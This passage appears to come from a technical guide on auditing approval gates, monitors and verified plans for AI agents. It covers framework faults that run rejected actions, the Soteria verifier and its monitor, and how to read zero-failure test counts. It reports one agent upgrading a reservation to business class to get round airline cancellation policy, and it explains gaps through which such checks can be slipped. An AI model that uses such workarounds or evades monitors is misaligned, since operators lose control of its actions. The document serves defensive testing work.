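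Deng and colleagues also scored two trivial programs. One always refused, so it prevented all 100 denied effects but completed none of the approved work. The other always acted and had the opposite result. An audit that measured only one of these two obligations would give one of the programs a perfect score.

The software around the models failed to carry out far more approved actions than the models did. CrewAI, an agent framework, skipped 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had stored the approvals, but its scheduler never returned to the approved step. A repaired copy completed all 672. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when a person approved two cancellations in one reply, only one was carried out. This happened in all three tasks tested with each model. Both cancellations went through when the person approved them in separate replies.

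A third framework, Agno, had faults that let through actions it should have stopped. In one test, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then went out, so the condition no longer held, but Agno made the transfer anyway in all four approved runs with each model. In a related test, the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. Agno ran the withdrawn transfer before processing the new instruction, again four times with each model.

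The last part of the audit used public workflows from n8n, a platform for automating business tasks. Of 100 workflows, 59 allowed a fair comparison between approving and rejecting. In 55, rejection stopped the action. The other four acted anyway:

- Three never looked at the answer. One of them sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post.
- The fourth followed its rejection branch, which then recorded the status as "Approved". Changing that one word to "Pending" fixed it.

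All four workflows contained an approval step. *Agentproof*, a tool that examines a workflow's structure before it runs, can detect when that step is missing, and *Agentproof* (2026) reports that such gaps were common among 18 selected workflows. This check takes little effort and is worth running, but it can't replace a test in which someone presses "Reject" and observes what the workflow does.

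The audit shows that these faults exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to cause trouble and repeated many of them. CrewAI's 672 approvals came from only 42 original proposals, so the figures don't mean that CrewAI loses half of all approved work in everyday use.

### Soteria checks every path through a plan

A test follows one path through a plan at a time, but if the plan has a precise structure, software can check all its paths before the agent calls any tool. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does this by having a model write the plan as a state machine. Each state is a stage of the task, and each move to another state makes at most one tool call. A condition called a guard determines whether the agent can make that move.

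Soteria also needs a formal version of the organisation's policy and a contract for each tool. Each contract states what must be true of the tool's inputs and what the tool guarantees about its result. A model drafts these, and people check and correct them. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks.

Suppose an airline allows a customer to cancel only if no flight on the reservation has been flown and the customer booked within the last 24 hours. A model writes this plan:

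1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate h, the number of hours since booking.
3. If h ≤ 24, cancel the reservation and finish. If h > 24, refuse and finish.

Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program that constructs and checks proofs automatically, and tries to prove three properties.

The first property is that every tool call satisfies the tool's input conditions. For the lookup, that means a valid reservation number.

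Next, the plan must not get stuck. Let K(s) be everything known when the agent reaches state s, and let g₁, …, gₙ be the guards on the moves out of it. Dafny has to prove that

K(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.

At step 3, h is always either at most 24 or more than 24, so the agent has a next move. If the plan's conditions were "less than 24" and "more than 24", the agent would have no next move for a booking made exactly 24 hours ago, and the proof would fail.

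Finally, every path must obey the policy. The rule about flown flights is

for every cancellation c there is a check f such that f ≺ c, res(f) = res(c) and result(f) = true,

where f ≺ c means that f happens before c, res gives the reservation number, and the check returns "true" if no flight has been flown. When h ≤ 24, the plan cancels without making any such check. The proof fails, and Soteria rejects the plan before any tool has run. It tells the model which rule failed, and the model adds the missing check after step 1, with a branch that refuses if a flight has already been flown.

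### What Soteria monitors while the agent works

The agent may not follow even a correct plan. In Soteria's usual setting, the agent is given the plan as a guide but still chooses its own tools. The model may also run out of attempts before producing a plan that Dafny can fully verify, in which case Soteria continues with the best plan it has.

A monitor therefore compares each proposed call with the rules and the calls already made. If the agent tries to cancel straight after the lookup, the monitor blocks the call and reports that the agent hasn't checked whether the flight has been flown. The agent can then check and try again. After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's contract. If they don't match, it ends the task, because the proof relied on that contract. At the end of the task, it looks for required steps that the agent hasn't completed, such as reading a file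 back after writing it.

Soteria recorded no violations in 207 tasks with each of four models. The best result from any other system was 93% of tasks without a violation. But a working monitor should produce zero violations, since it blocks anything that breaks the rules used to count them. He et al. also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

They measured each part's contribution on 50 airline tasks:

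| Version | Violations with GPT-5.4-mini | Violations with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 13 | 27 |
| Plan with proof | 10 | 24 |
| The same, with reusable sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

The monitor provides nearly all the protection. Proof alone also barely changed the share of tasks that agents completed within the rules, which rose from 44% to 46% with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 32% with Gemini.

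With Claude Opus 4.6, the complete Soteria system completed 88% of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56% for the best alternative. The advantage is less certain with smaller models. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, which monitors rules without a verified plan, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. With Opus, each airline task cost about $0.80 using Soteria and $0.32 without it, because Soteria wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

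For the payment company, the refund agent is the better candidate, because refunds follow a short procedure with rules that people can write down. Soteria rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier state, which rules out a coding agent's usual cycle of editing and testing. A monitor on a few dangerous operations is more practical for the coding agent.

### Where a proof stops

A proof shows that a plan obeys the rules as written, but the rules may be wrong. In one run without Soteria, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that the customer could cancel it, a workaround that the airline's policy doesn't permit. The full version of Soteria's cancellation rule accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup shows as business class. On its own, that rule would accept this workaround if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade.

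The proof also assumes that tools do what their contracts state. If the flown check returns "true" for a flight that has already departed, the plan will cancel the reservation and every proof will still hold. The monitor can catch a result that contradicts the contract, but not a plausible wrong answer. Even when a result is clearly bad, the tool may already have made its change. Because a proof about tool calls relies on the tools' contracts, it also doesn't cover a commit hook that runs inside one of those calls.

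Some proofs cover only a limited number of events. *Anumati* (2026) describes a consent process with seven states and checks it with a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach. All nine properties held, but the check allowed at most four recorded events in each round of consent, so a fault that needs a fifth event could remain.

The code may also differ from the verified design. *AgentRFC* (2026) takes each rule-breaking sequence that the model checker finds and replays it against the real software to show whether the fault in the design also exists in the code. Finding faults that exist only in the code still requires ordinary tests.

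### Reading a count of zero

A test report with no failures doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
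| 299 | 1.0% |
| 576 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Wang's approval token, described in "Binding an approval to the action that runs", had no temporal failures in 20 replayed runs. Even taken at face value, that result means the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. ARGUS, described in "Keeping safeguards in force when the plan changes", had no failures in 576 runs, which lowers the limit to about 0.5%. Some papers give slightly higher limits because they calculate a two-sided interval. Deng and colleagues, for example, give 3.7% for no failures in 100.

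Even a 0.5% chance of failure per deployment can matter. At that rate, a company that made 200 deployments a year would have about a 63% chance of at least one failure in the year.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they rarely are. The 576 ARGUS runs by Ma and colleagues repeated 12 task templates across four models. If every run of a template succeeded or failed together, there would be only 12 independent results, and the limit would be about 22%. The right figure is probably between that and the limit for 576 independent runs. Testers usually learn more from a new kind of task than from another run of an old one. Ma and colleagues add that the zero count doesn't establish that a production system has a gate in front of every operation.

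These figures are even less reliable when there are attackers, because the calculation assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. An attacker looks for a case the testers missed and can then repeat it. In the database experiments by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, unsafe writes were rare when other changes arrived at random, but common when the researchers timed those changes to cause harm. The company should also hire testers who know the design and can adapt their attacks to it. If they find nothing, the company should report what they tried and for how long, but should not calculate a failure rate from those attempts.

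Each figure applies only to the software tested. Wang tested Claude Code 2.1.197, and by the end of September 2026 version 2.1.283 had changed the mode in which most sessions start. The company should pin the versions it uses and rerun the scripted tests before each update. Joshi keeps a table of thousands of permission decisions, recalculates it after every change and has someone approve each difference. A new model doesn't change those decisions, but it may attempt different calls, so the company should also repeat the tests that use the real model.

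Changes to the company's own rules also need testing, even when they only widen permissions. This example adapts one about deletions from *Agenra* (2026). Suppose an agent may refund customer A once and customer B once. The harness lists B's permission first and always uses the first one that fits. An administrator then widens B's permission to cover either customer. Refunding A now uses up the widened permission, so B's refund fails, and the agent can refund A a second time because A's original permission is still unused.

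### Release checklist

When ordinary software makes a check, such as comparing an approved commit with the requested one, a single failed test should block the release. A classifier will always make some mistakes, so the company should set an acceptable error rate before testing it and back it up with another control, such as a withheld credential.

| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Any tool changes the project or an outside system, or sends out private data, during planning | Block |
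| A repository, agent, subagent or resumed session gains permissions without the consent of the user or an administrator | Block |
| A changed, expired, withdrawn or already used approval releases an action | Block |
| An action starts after "Reject" or "Stop", or a stopped command keeps running | Block |
| A deployment or payment goes ahead after a fact it depends on has changed | Block |
| A deployment or payment goes ahead without a required safeguard | Block |
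| A planted mistake in a permission check passes every test | Block until a test catches it |
| A tool, mode or transition has no expected result | Block, or remove it from the release |
| Approved work stays unfinished | Block if half-finished work does harm, as with one of two linked payments; otherwise release only if the user can see what is unfinished |
| The harness asks again about something the user has already approved | Release, but fix it soon, because needless prompts encourage people to approve without reading |

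After repairing a failure, the company should rerun the whole matrix, since a change to one check can alter the result of another.
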